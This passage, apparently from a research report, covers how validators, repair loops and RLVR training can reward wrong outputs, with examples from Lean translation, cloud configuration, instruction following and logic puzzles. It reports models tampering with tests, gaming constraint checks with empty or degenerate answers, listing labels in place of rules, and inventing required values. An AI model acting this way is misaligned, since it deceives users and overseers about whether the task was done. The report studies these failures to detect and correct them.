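A message changes the next attempt's probabilities to g′ and h′, so the correct share of the repaired outputs becomes g′/(g′ + h′). This share can be higher or lower than before, depending on the message's content.

Some error messages contain information about the task. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents write security software in a language whose tools try to prove that the code meets its specification for all inputs. When a proof fails, the tool returns a precise error, often with a counterexample, and a model that fixes the code for that case has probably removed a real fault. For the pump record, a rule that the equipment's name must appear in the operator's log would work the same way. The message "P-1 does not appear in the log" would prompt the model to reread the log, which mentions only P-7.

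Other messages give information only about the validator. If the follow-up list is empty and the message reads "follow_up needs at least one entry", the model can pass the check and end the loop either by copying the order to replace the seal or by writing "Routine check of pump".

A message can also raise the number of correct answers while lowering their share of accepted outputs. If g and h are still 0.2 and 0.1 on the first attempt, and the message changes them to g′ = 0.3 and h′ = 0.4 on the second, 79% of requests pass after two attempts. The share of requests answered correctly rises from 20% to 41%, but the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 67% to 52%.

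### Translating theorems into Lean

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of a repair loop. It tested how faithfully language models write theorem statements in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Lean's acceptance of a proof is strong evidence once the theorem's statement is fixed, but someone has to write that statement in Lean first.

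The test used 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. Each model had to write only the statement in Lean, with a placeholder for the proof. Compiling shows that every symbol in the file exists and that the parts fit together grammatically, but not that the Lean statement means the same thing as the textbook statement.

The same theorem can have several faithful Lean versions, so the researchers had no reference answers to match. They counted an output as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored its meaning at least 9 out of 10. They then checked this criterion against human judgments.

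| Outputs reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of the main system's outputs that met the criterion | One expert | Confirmed 67 as faithful |
| All 67 of its outputs that compiled but failed the criterion | Three people, working blind | Majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful |
| 59 outputs from Aristotle, another company's system | The same three people | Majority agreed with the criterion on 54 |

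The criterion therefore rarely passes a bad translation but rejects some good ones. The human labels aren't perfect either. Two of the three blind reviewers are authors of the paper, the reviewers often disagreed, and Lean checks later showed that the majority had approved at least three unfaithful statements.

The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 with three tools. It could request a draft from a model trained for such translations, search the web and Lean's mathematical library, and run the compiler and read its errors. A run ended when the output first passed Lean's check, when the agent declared itself finished, or after 24 steps. The prompt told the agent to check the meaning before finishing, but the program didn't enforce this.

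Of the 227 outputs, 198 compiled (87.2%) and 131 met the criterion (57.7%), a gap of 67 outputs, or 29.5 percentage points. The reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 as real errors (23.8 points) and judged the other 13 faithful. Zhang and colleagues also allow for the few errors among outputs that met the criterion, and estimate that 30% of the compiling outputs were unfaithful, so q is about 0.30.

### A false theorem that compiles

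In one textbook exercise, students must prove that a nonempty set G of square matrices contains the identity matrix if G is closed under products and inverses. For any matrix A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, and so is their product, which is the identity.

In words, the agent's Lean statement was:

```
Given:     G is not empty
           if A and B are in G, then A·B is in G
           if A is in G, then A⁻¹ is in G
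Conclude:  the identity matrix is in G
```

An ordinary reader takes "closed under inverses" to mean that every matrix in G has an inverse, though some matrices have none. In Lean's library, A⁻¹ must have a value for every A, so the library defines it as the zero matrix when A has no inverse. The translation therefore looks literal but doesn't require every matrix in G to have an inverse.

Now let G contain only the zero matrix. G isn't empty, and zero times zero is zero, which is in G. The library's inverse of zero is also zero, so the last condition holds too. But the identity matrix is not in G, so the Lean statement is false, although the textbook's is true. The agent needed to add the condition that every matrix in G has an inverse.

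The compiler reported no error because each line is grammatical. People and models also found the flaw hard to see. GPT-5.2 gave the statement 6 and Gemini gave it 10, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. In another confirmed error, a cruder one, the textbook sets a condition on every loop in a region of the complex plane, but the Lean version introduces each loop and never uses it, so the condition always holds.

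### What compiler feedback added

Neither example shows whether the error was in the agent's first draft or came from a repair. To find out what feedback contributes, Zhang and colleagues ran all eight combinations of the three tools on the same statements. "Faithful" here means an output met the criterion, because people reviewed only the full agent's runs.

| Tools | Compiled | Faithful | Faithful share of compiling outputs |
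|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 83% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 73% |
| Draft and feedback | 207 | 122 | 59% |
| Feedback | 203 | 127 | 63% |
| Draft, search and feedback | 198 | 131 | 66% |
| Search and feedback | 189 | 132 | 70% |

Across the four pairs of settings that differ only in feedback, adding the compiler's messages raised the compilation rate by an average of 49.3 points and the faithfulness rate by 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half the rise in compilation, came from an increase in outputs that compiled but had the wrong meaning by the criterion.

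Adding feedback alone raised the number of outputs that compiled from 54 to 203, and the number of those that were faithful from 45 to 127. The faithful share fell from 83% to 63%, so q rose from 17% to 37%. Removing the loop to lower q would lose 82 faithful translations. If the loop stays, reporting the pass rate would present 76 doubtful translations as successes, up from nine without it.

The feedback rarely spoiled a good translation. With it, 90 statements became faithful and only eight stopped being faithful. Even if all eight became accepted errors and all nine earlier errors remained, at least 59 of the 76 accepted errors must come from statements that had not compiled without feedback. The loop got these translations to compile without making them faithful, so the compiler no longer caught the failures.

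For 34 of the 67 statements in the full agent's gap, GPT-5.2 produced a faithful version under one of the other tool settings. Choosing the best of eight runs makes any system look better, but the result still suggests that the loop often stopped at a wrong version when the model could have written a correct one.

Among the four settings with feedback, ranking by pass rate gives the exact reverse of ranking by number of faithful outputs. The differences in the faithful counts are small enough to be chance, so the reversal may not recur. There is stronger evidence that search reduces errors. Adding it to feedback cut the number of compiling but unfaithful outputs from 76 to 57, apparently because the agent could look up what the library's terms mean. Search also lowered the pass rate, so a developer who tuned the agent for compilation would have removed it.

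Long runs were less likely to end in a faithful statement. With feedback, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps did, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because a run that never compiles tends to continue to the limit and counts as unfaithful. Across the four settings, 111 of 908 runs never compiled. If all 111 were among the longest runs, the other 46 long runs compiled, and 18 of those 46 (39%) were faithful. So the faithful share of compiling outputs was at least 82.9% for the shortest runs and at most 39% for the longest. The extra steps needn't have caused the errors, since harder statements also take longer, but the number of steps is easy to record and the pass rate doesn't include it.

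### Newer models and a fallible judge

All of these results come from GPT-5.2, and newer models did better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and one attempt per statement. Astra's outputs compiled 94.3% of the time and Opus's 96.0%, both higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's rate with its repair loop. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's outputs, compared with 21% of its own single attempts.

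These figures leave gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points, which represent 54 outputs that compiled but failed the judge. The researchers had Opus 5.5, using Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol review each one. The review found four translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. It attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements and seven to a mixture of the two. Reading these gaps like the earlier one would have meant counting about one compiling output in eight as wrong.

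One rejected output concerned a theorem about two continuous functions that agree on a dense set of points. The theorem needs a condition on the space the functions map into, but the textbook puts it on the space they map from. Both models copied the error, as a faithful translation might. GPT-5.2 gave Astra's version a score of 4 and Opus's version a score of 10, although the two were essentially identical.

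Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine pairs of outputs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting another model. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

So the gap between outputs that compiled and outputs judged faithful came mainly from the agent's errors in one case and from the judge's errors in the other. When a system makes few mistakes, most of the judge's rejections are false alarms, even if the judge is no worse than before.

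For the newer result, Opus reviewed its own outputs, and on cases with human labels the review missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted, so errors in them were not counted. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

Neither Astra nor Opus used a repair loop, so the experiment can't show how feedback would affect their outputs. But only 13 of Astra's outputs and nine of Opus's failed to compile, and a loop that stops once an output compiles would change only those. On these statements, it could therefore add at most 13 wrong outputs that compile for Astra and nine for Opus. With GPT-5.2, feedback turned at least 59 failures into compiling outputs that the judges rejected. A loop could add more such errors on material where first attempts still fail often.

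### Cloud configurations that deploy

Engineers use infrastructure-as-code files to specify cloud servers, databases and networks. These files allow a harder test than compilation, because the cloud provider can try to build what they describe. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a repair loop called IaCGen around this test and tried it on 153 tasks for Amazon's cloud.

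IaCGen's validator has three stages. The first checks the file's punctuation and indentation. The second runs cfn-lint, which compares the contents with Amazon's rules for each service. The third deploys the file in an empty test account and deletes everything afterwards. When a file fails a stage, the pipeline first tells the model only which stage it failed. After two more failures at that stage, the pipeline gives the model the full error message for up to four further attempts.

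On average across six models, 24.6% of first attempts deployed. The share rose to 51.6% within five attempts, 70.7% within ten and 74.8% within fifteen. Most of the gain came after the models saw the full messages. The results varied widely by model. Claude 3.5 went from 30.2% to 95.5%, while GPT-4o went from 22.7% to 55.2% and gained almost nothing after its tenth attempt.

The formula for blind retries predicts that the pass rate will approach 100%, with no such plateau, whenever g + h is above zero. Palavalli and Santolucito also saw a plateau when they ran 165 of GPT-4o's cloud files through ten rounds of cfn-lint messages. The total number of errors stopped falling at about the fifth round, because some fixes introduced new errors. In their loop, the model received only its latest file and the messages about it. IaCGen keeps the whole conversation. When Zhang, Pan and colleagues removed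 that history, Claude 3.5 often brought back errors it had already fixed, and its average number of attempts rose from 4.6 to 5.4.

IaCGen's best-known result, a deployment rate over 90% for every model and 98% for the two Claude models, comes from a different experiment, in which a cloud engineer joined the loop to tell the models what to change and the limit rose to 25 attempts. The engineer wrote this advice with the reference solutions at hand, so these rates do not measure what a model can do with a validator's messages alone.

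The researchers then asked whether the files did what the user wanted and whether they were secure. Each measure has its own denominator.

| Measure | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys at the first attempt | 24.6% | 153 tasks, average of six models |
| Deploys within 15 attempts, automatic messages only | 74.8% | The same |
| Deploys within 25 attempts, with an engineer's advice | Over 90% for every model | The same |
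| Has every required component and setting | 25.2% | Last file for each of 51 sampled tasks, average of six models |
| Passes every applicable security policy | 8.4% | Deployable files to which at least one policy applied |

The 25.2% figure is based on a cloud expert's list of the components and settings that each of the 51 tasks required. On average, 58.8% of the files had all the components and 40.5% had all the settings. The requests were often vague, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable choices that the expert's list didn't allow for.

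The security figure is also strict because a single failed policy check fails the whole file, although files passed 75.3% of the individual checks. A failed policy is a fault that deployment can't detect, but it doesn't always mean that the model ignored the request, because the user may never have asked for that policy.

We can't get q by subtracting these percentages from the deployment rate, because they describe different sets of files. Zhang, Pan and colleagues don't state whether the files they tested for intent and security had benefited from the engineer's advice. They also measured intent only on the last file, so their results can't show whether repair made the files more or less faithful. *Beyond Compilation* allows that comparison for Lean because it ran the same statements with and without feedback.

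IaCGen's error records suggest how a repair might go wrong. The most common error was a required value left blank, which some models did on purpose when the request didn't supply the information, such as an email address for alerts. After an error message that the parameter "must have values", some models made one up. If the invented value is the name of a network, deployment fails because no such network exists. A template with an invented email address would deploy, but the alerts would go to a stranger or to nobody. The required fields in Usman's experiment also push a model to invent missing values, and a repair loop adds to that by returning the error until the model supplies one.

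The models in that study are now old, and the Lean results are a reason not to assume that its percentages still hold. A newer but much smaller study of a related task, *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (Grynets, Fursov and colleagues, 2026), gave a frontier model the source code of three applications and asked for the files needed to run each one as a set of connected services. All three ran, one of them after a version update, but they lacked the network separation that the original developers had set up, along with other arrangements for security and production use. The model was never told that the developers wanted these, so it didn't disobey a request. The study didn't measure a repair loop, and with three cases it shows only that a current model can still produce a working deployment that its owners would not want to use.

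A loop could correct such faults only if something in it compared the result with the request. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for office tasks. After the model acts, the system reads the result back by a separate route, such as reopening a saved workbook, and compares it with the user's instruction. For a cloud file, that would mean listing the components the provider created and comparing them with the request. The resulting message might be "the user asked for two databases and there is one", which no linter could produce. But when the request is in ordinary language, the comparison usually needs another language model, so Roitman's critic can then be persuaded by an output as well as fooled by it.

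## Training a model on its validator

A repair loop does not change the model, so the next request starts from the same probabilities. Developers can also use a validator during training, where its verdicts change what the model tends to write. This technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty validators, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most open step-by-step reasoning models now rely on it.

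*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the validator gives each one a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

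Suppose the model writes eight records from the pump log. Two are correct and pass, two name the wrong pump and pass, and four fail. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every passing record has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 and every failing record has −1. The update therefore reinforces the records that name the wrong pump as strongly as the correct ones. If only one of the eight records passes, its advantage is about 2.6, so the update reinforces it more strongly even if it is wrong.

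Blind retries don't change the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those that pass, but training can. In Rad and colleagues' idealized version of the training update, when several kinds of answer get equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A wrong answer that always passes the validator gets the same reward as a correct one. Under this idealized update, a model that starts out writing "Routine check of pump" more often than the order to replace the seal would end up writing only the useless entry.

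Some developers use a schema check as a reward. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one that gives 1 for valid JSON with every required field of the right type, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped fields, and 0 otherwise. An answer with the wrong legal conclusion can still earn 1, so the method uses this reward only temporarily, to supplement a primary one. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that its rewards for format and length don't distinguish text based on the prompt from "generic filler", and adds a model judge to do so. The reward in *SO-Bench* (2025) also covered whether the values were right, but training a small model on it raised schema validity substantially and the accuracy of the values only slightly.

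### Tampering and drift

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In machine learning, reward hacking is when a model earns high rewards without doing the intended task.

Some models pass a validator by tampering with it instead of doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which models overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or made a program exit early so that it would count as passing. Other models leave the validator alone but drift toward outputs that exploit what it doesn't check. The model doesn't have to plan this, because training reinforces any output that passes, including one that skips the real work. Developers can prevent tampering by denying the model access to the validator, or detect it afterwards by searching for altered files. That search won't reveal drift, because the validator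 still works as its designers wrote it.

### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

Training models to follow precise instructions has produced a clear case of drift. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts. Each prompt combines a request someone made to a chatbot with one or two added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. A short Python function checks each constraint, but nothing checks whether the response answers the request.

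The same researchers used functions of this kind as a training reward, a method they call IF-RLVR. It raised the IFBench score of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges general helpfulness, the score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt asked which discount would maximize a flower shop's profit and required the answer to include certain words. The trained model repeated those words over and over.

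*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) looked for the same problem in frontier models. Three model judges rated how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request on its own, it wrote an explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which the judges scored 2.00 but IFBench gave full credit.

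Among the frontier models in the comparison, those that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, nevertheless rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone. The comparison can't show that training on validators caused the pattern, because the model developers' methods differ in many other ways.

Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models themselves in five settings: Qwen3 at two sizes, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Tülu 3. The training set had 95,373 prompts with up to five constraints each. On average, IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 and cut response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five settings.

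In one request, the model had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, it explained the function in three sentences and passed the validator. After training, it responded only with the word "config", which also passed.

A one-word answer and a full explanation earn the same reward when they pass, but the one-word answer can pass more reliably. If full explanations passed 60% of the time and single words always passed, their average rewards would be 0.6 and 1, and training would favor single words. The study's results fit this account. Quality fell most on prompts with constraints about individual words, where the original models had failed most often, and responses to those prompts also became much shorter.

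Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. It fell by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, though some loss there might be acceptable in exchange for meeting a difficult constraint.

### A reward that also covers the request

The correction that Yoon and colleagues propose starts from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraint and y the response, then

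p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The validator's reward is a proxy for p(c | y, x), the probability that the response meets the constraint. It omits p(y | x), the probability of the response given the request alone. A string of five numbers scores well on the constraint but is a very improbable answer to a request for an explanation.

The CALIF method adds a limited reward for the missing factor. It computes L, the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to a response when given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, L averaged −1.50 before IF-RLVR (a typical probability of 22% per token) and −5.91 afterwards (0.3%).

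Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The value of L for the answer with constraints becomes a floor, L0, and the value for the answer without them becomes a ceiling, L1. If r is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is:

```
r           if L is below L0
r + 0.1     if L is from L0 to L1 and r is above 0
0           if L is above L1
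```

If the floor is above the ceiling, no response can earn the bonus, and the reward is r up to the ceiling and 0 beyond it.

The method needs a ceiling because a model can game likelihood too. When the researchers simply gave a larger bonus for a higher L, Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The table shows how each reward affected that model.

| Reward used in training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
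|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Validator only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Validator plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and quality to 4.59. The gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half the gain from the validator alone. Some of the difference must come from responses like "config", which few users would find useful, but the study doesn't measure how much.

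Other remedies also lost part of the gain. Yoon and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, but it restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality only at a setting where constraint satisfaction barely rose, from 22.22 to 23.00. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward from a model trained to predict people's preferences, Tülu 3 scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, near its original level, but only 30 on IFBench.

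Model judges produced all these quality scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge in the training experiments. Its instructions mention depth and creativity as well as relevance, so it may give low scores to short answers that would satisfy a user, and the study reports no human ratings. But the decline doesn't depend on one judge. IF-RLVR improved on the original models in only 14 of 45 measures from three benchmarks with their own scoring criteria, while CALIF improved on them in 40. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same trade-off a year earlier with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Some bad answers are also obvious without a judge, such as "config" as an explanation of a function.

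Training on constraints doesn't always lower general quality. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*VERIF*, 2025) trained two models on the average of two scores, one from code checks and one from a model that judged softer constraints, such as style. On AlpacaEval 2, one model rose from 7.9 to 22.0 and the other fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

IFBench's functions ignore the request completely. Helff and colleagues studied a validator that does test the answer to the request, though incompletely. In their puzzles, a model reads descriptions of trains and must write a general rule for which ones travel east. In simplified form:

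```
Facts:      train0 has a red car and goes east
            train1 has a blue car and goes west
Rule:       a train goes east if it has a red car
Shortcut:   train0 goes east, train1 goes west
```

A correct rule can take many forms, so validators for such puzzles often apply the model's answer to the examples and check the resulting labels. The shortcut passes because it gets both labels right, but it is useless for any other train.

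To detect this shortcut, the researchers rename the objects in a puzzle but keep their properties. For example, train0 becomes t1, and its red car becomes c1 but stays red. They then apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle, which is logically identical. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of trains fails because it refers to train0, a name that no longer exists. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test also catches lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1". It needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose internals are secret.

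The next table shows results for three of OpenAI's 2025 models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is what the pass rate would have been if the validator had checked only labels.

| Model | Found a working rule | Used a shortcut | Would pass a label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
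| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The label check ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-5 nano comes first, though it found a rule for only 3% of the puzzles. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when it reasoned more. It never used one on the benchmark's 1,000 puzzles at low effort, but did so more than 80 times at high effort. The extra effort also helped it solve many more of the hard puzzles properly.

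None of the models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR used shortcuts, though they had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. But the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3 also used none, even though they were trained with RLVR. OLMo 3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR, used 13 shortcuts.

A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the validator between them. One copy earned its reward from the label check and the other from the renamed puzzles. The maximum reward was 10.

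In the run that used the label check, the label score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. A developer who watched only the label score would have seen steady improvement throughout the first run. The experiment had one run per validator and covered one kind of puzzle, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tasks.

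### Naturally occurring errors in a test suite

One trick works on nearly every train puzzle, but the gaps in ordinary software tests are more scattered. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on such tests. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per exercise.

Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 250 exercises for 400 steps. In one condition, programs earned a reward for passing the original tests, and in the other, for passing the extra tests. Each condition had five runs, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable loss of ability.

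The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other group. On 292 exercises that neither group had trained on, they scored 0.20 points lower, and the 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75. The weak original tests therefore inflated the reward during training without measurably reducing the models' ability.

Some of the extra reward went to faulty programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs in the records that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 47.6% to be genuinely wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as defects in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so all of the positive training signal went to programs that failed the extra tests.

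Wrong programs that passed the validator didn't become a larger share of the rewarded programs as training continued. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. The combination of exercise and error that produced the most wrong passes had 55 programs, all different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Two other model families showed no growth over 800 steps, although the test could have missed a modest rise in one of them.

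The finding of "no measurable loss" is limited because the study can't exclude a loss of 0.75 points. Training improved these small models by only about two points on the new exercises, so such a loss would be about a third of the gain. On new exercises with weak original tests, the first model scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart, but a second model family showed a difference in the opposite direction. These results don't settle whether the weak tests harmed performance on those exercises.

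### When training tolerates a faulty validator

Zhang's result seems to support a broader claim that training can withstand a good deal of validator error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on MBPP by reversing the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, Qwen3 8B scored within one point of what it achieved when trained with correct rewards. At 30%, it lost about two points, though the intervals include larger losses. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

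The model could still learn because random reversals partly cancel out. If the chance of a reversal is p, an answer's average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct value. At p = 20%, the average advantage still has the correct sign and 60% of its correct size.

Rad and colleagues give a more general condition using J, the share of correct answers that the validator accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their theoretical model, random validator errors only slow learning when J is above zero, but the language model gets worse when J is below zero. The judge in ReqGenX accepted 87% of good notes and 29% of bad ones, so its J is 0.58, and training on it should work if its mistakes are random. Among well-formed records, a schema check accepts correct and incorrect ones alike, so J is zero and the reward does not favor correct records.

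Real validators' mistakes are often consistent. For example, a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments don't model such persistent errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested whether training still tolerated errors when the supposedly wrong answers in the data really were wrong. It used the model's own mistakes as reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were.

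In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced much worse outcomes by giving the validator a flaw that a model could exploit. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, with a validator that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their responses with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code and invented its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct validator.

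The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, the validator accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and accuracy leveled off. The researchers then cut the accepted range in half, keeping only the answers on one side of the correct value. The new validator made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it trained the models to err in one direction.

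Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether one habit can earn passes on many different requests. Random reversals don't reward any particular habit. In MBPP, a wrong program usually passes only the tests for its own exercise, which probably explains why Zhang found so little effect. By contrast, a very short response satisfies many of IFBench's constraints, and a list of labels passes on any train puzzle, so training can reinforce the same behavior thousands of times. Training can reinforce a habit only if the model sometimes produces it.

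The evidence for tolerance is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards. Qwen may have seen many of the problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from their openings, but researchers still dispute the cause.

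A validator's error rate can also change during training. When Egashira and colleagues' validator accepted nearby answers, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Training a model on the ReqGenX judge would teach the model to write more of whatever the judge accepts, so the developer would have to measure the judge's error rate again on the new notes.

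## Adding more checks: patched rules and model judges

When wrong outputs pass a validator, developers usually write a rule to catch them or run a second validator, often a model judge, after the first. Either step can lower the accepted-error share only if the new check detects errors that the existing ones miss.

### Five failures in one Lean pipeline

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a pipeline that tries to determine whether the theorems in a mathematics article are new. A model first translates each theorem into Lean, and a program decides whether to accept the translation. During development, Porto recorded five kinds of bad translation that compiled. Porto reports that each kind led to a new guard, which then let the next kind through, but describes the response to only three of the five.

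| What compiled | Response | What still passed |
|---|---|---|
| An empty file | Require at least one theorem, lemma or definition | A placeholder definition |
| A placeholder definition | Tell the model more firmly not to trivialize definitions | A correct definition with no theorem |
| A correct definition with no theorem | None described | A definition with a gap in it |
| A definition with a gap in it | Reject files with gaps, which works only if the checker looks in the right place | Half of a theorem |
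| Half of a theorem | None described | The list ends here |

In the first run, all five files were empty, and a file with nothing in it contains no errors. After Porto required some content, one file contained this line:

```
def CongruentNumber := True
```

A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The line has nothing to do with triangles, but it passed because it is a definition. Porto then changed the prompt, and the model wrote a correct definition for the same article and left out the theorem.

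The fourth failure was possible because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of missing content. The model was translating only statements, so the pipeline had to allow "sorry" where a proof would go, but a definition could use it too. In the last failure, everything in the Lean file was correct, but the file stated only that one condition implies another, while the article's theorem stated that the two are equivalent.

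Each response targeted a failure that Porto had already seen, so the next failure to pass was one the rules didn't yet cover. The failures also became harder to notice. An empty file is obvious to anyone who opens it, and a rule requiring a theorem would be easy to add. But recognizing that a file states only one direction of an equivalence requires reading the article, so no rule that examines only the Lean file, as Porto's did, can catch it.

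The guards helped. In a later evaluation, translations of seven out of ten articles passed. Porto compared each of the seven with its article and judged four faithful. Of the other three, one had a gap in the central definition, one contained only half of an equivalence, and one defined a random event so that it always happens. This last flaw is much like the placeholder that the new prompt was supposed to prevent.

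One developer's record can't establish how often such failures occur or whether they would appear in the same order in other pipelines. Porto was the only reader and did not work blind. The four faithful translations came from the articles Porto had used to choose the translation model, while the three unfaithful ones came from a comparison group that may have been harder. *Beyond Compilation*, which covers 227 statements and used several reviewers, is better evidence of how often such failures occur.

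Porto concludes that human review is unavoidable because syntactic rules can't determine what a statement means. The five failures support this conclusion for rules that check only the Lean file, but they aren't evidence about a checker that also reads the article, as a model judge could.

### Fixed rules, then a model judge

*SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of check. Its pipeline extracts the rules from companies' guidelines for data-labeling projects and turns them into documents such as annotator instructions and job descriptions.

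The first layer has 26 deterministic constraints: 14 for the extracted rules, four for examples and eight for records of gaps in the guidelines. They cover required fields, types, allowed values and internal consistency. A rule that meets its constraints goes to a model judge, which scores it from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness, and whether its audience, category and severity are right.

The pipeline acts on the lowest of the five scores. It approves the rule automatically if that score is 4 or 5, sends it to a person if it is 2 or 3, and rejects it if it is 1. A rule with four scores of 5 and one of 2 averages 4.4, so an average would hide its weak point. Rules that the model inferred rather than found in the guidelines always go to a person.

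The pipeline extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents. Of these, 99.1% passed the constraints. Based on the judge's scores, the pipeline approved 71.4% automatically, sent 28.6% to human review and rejected none. A separate module that compares rules with one another found 117 duplicates, 84 of which the pipeline had already approved. Each of those rules could look good by itself, so catching them took a check that used information about the other rules.

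The paper's main results rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Reported result | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| 96% of documents succeeded | 115 of 120 documents completed the extraction stage |
| 99.1% of rules passed the first layer | The pipeline's own constraints |
| 71.4% of rules approved | The pipeline's own judge |
| 3.2% of rules hallucinated | An automatic measure of text similarity |
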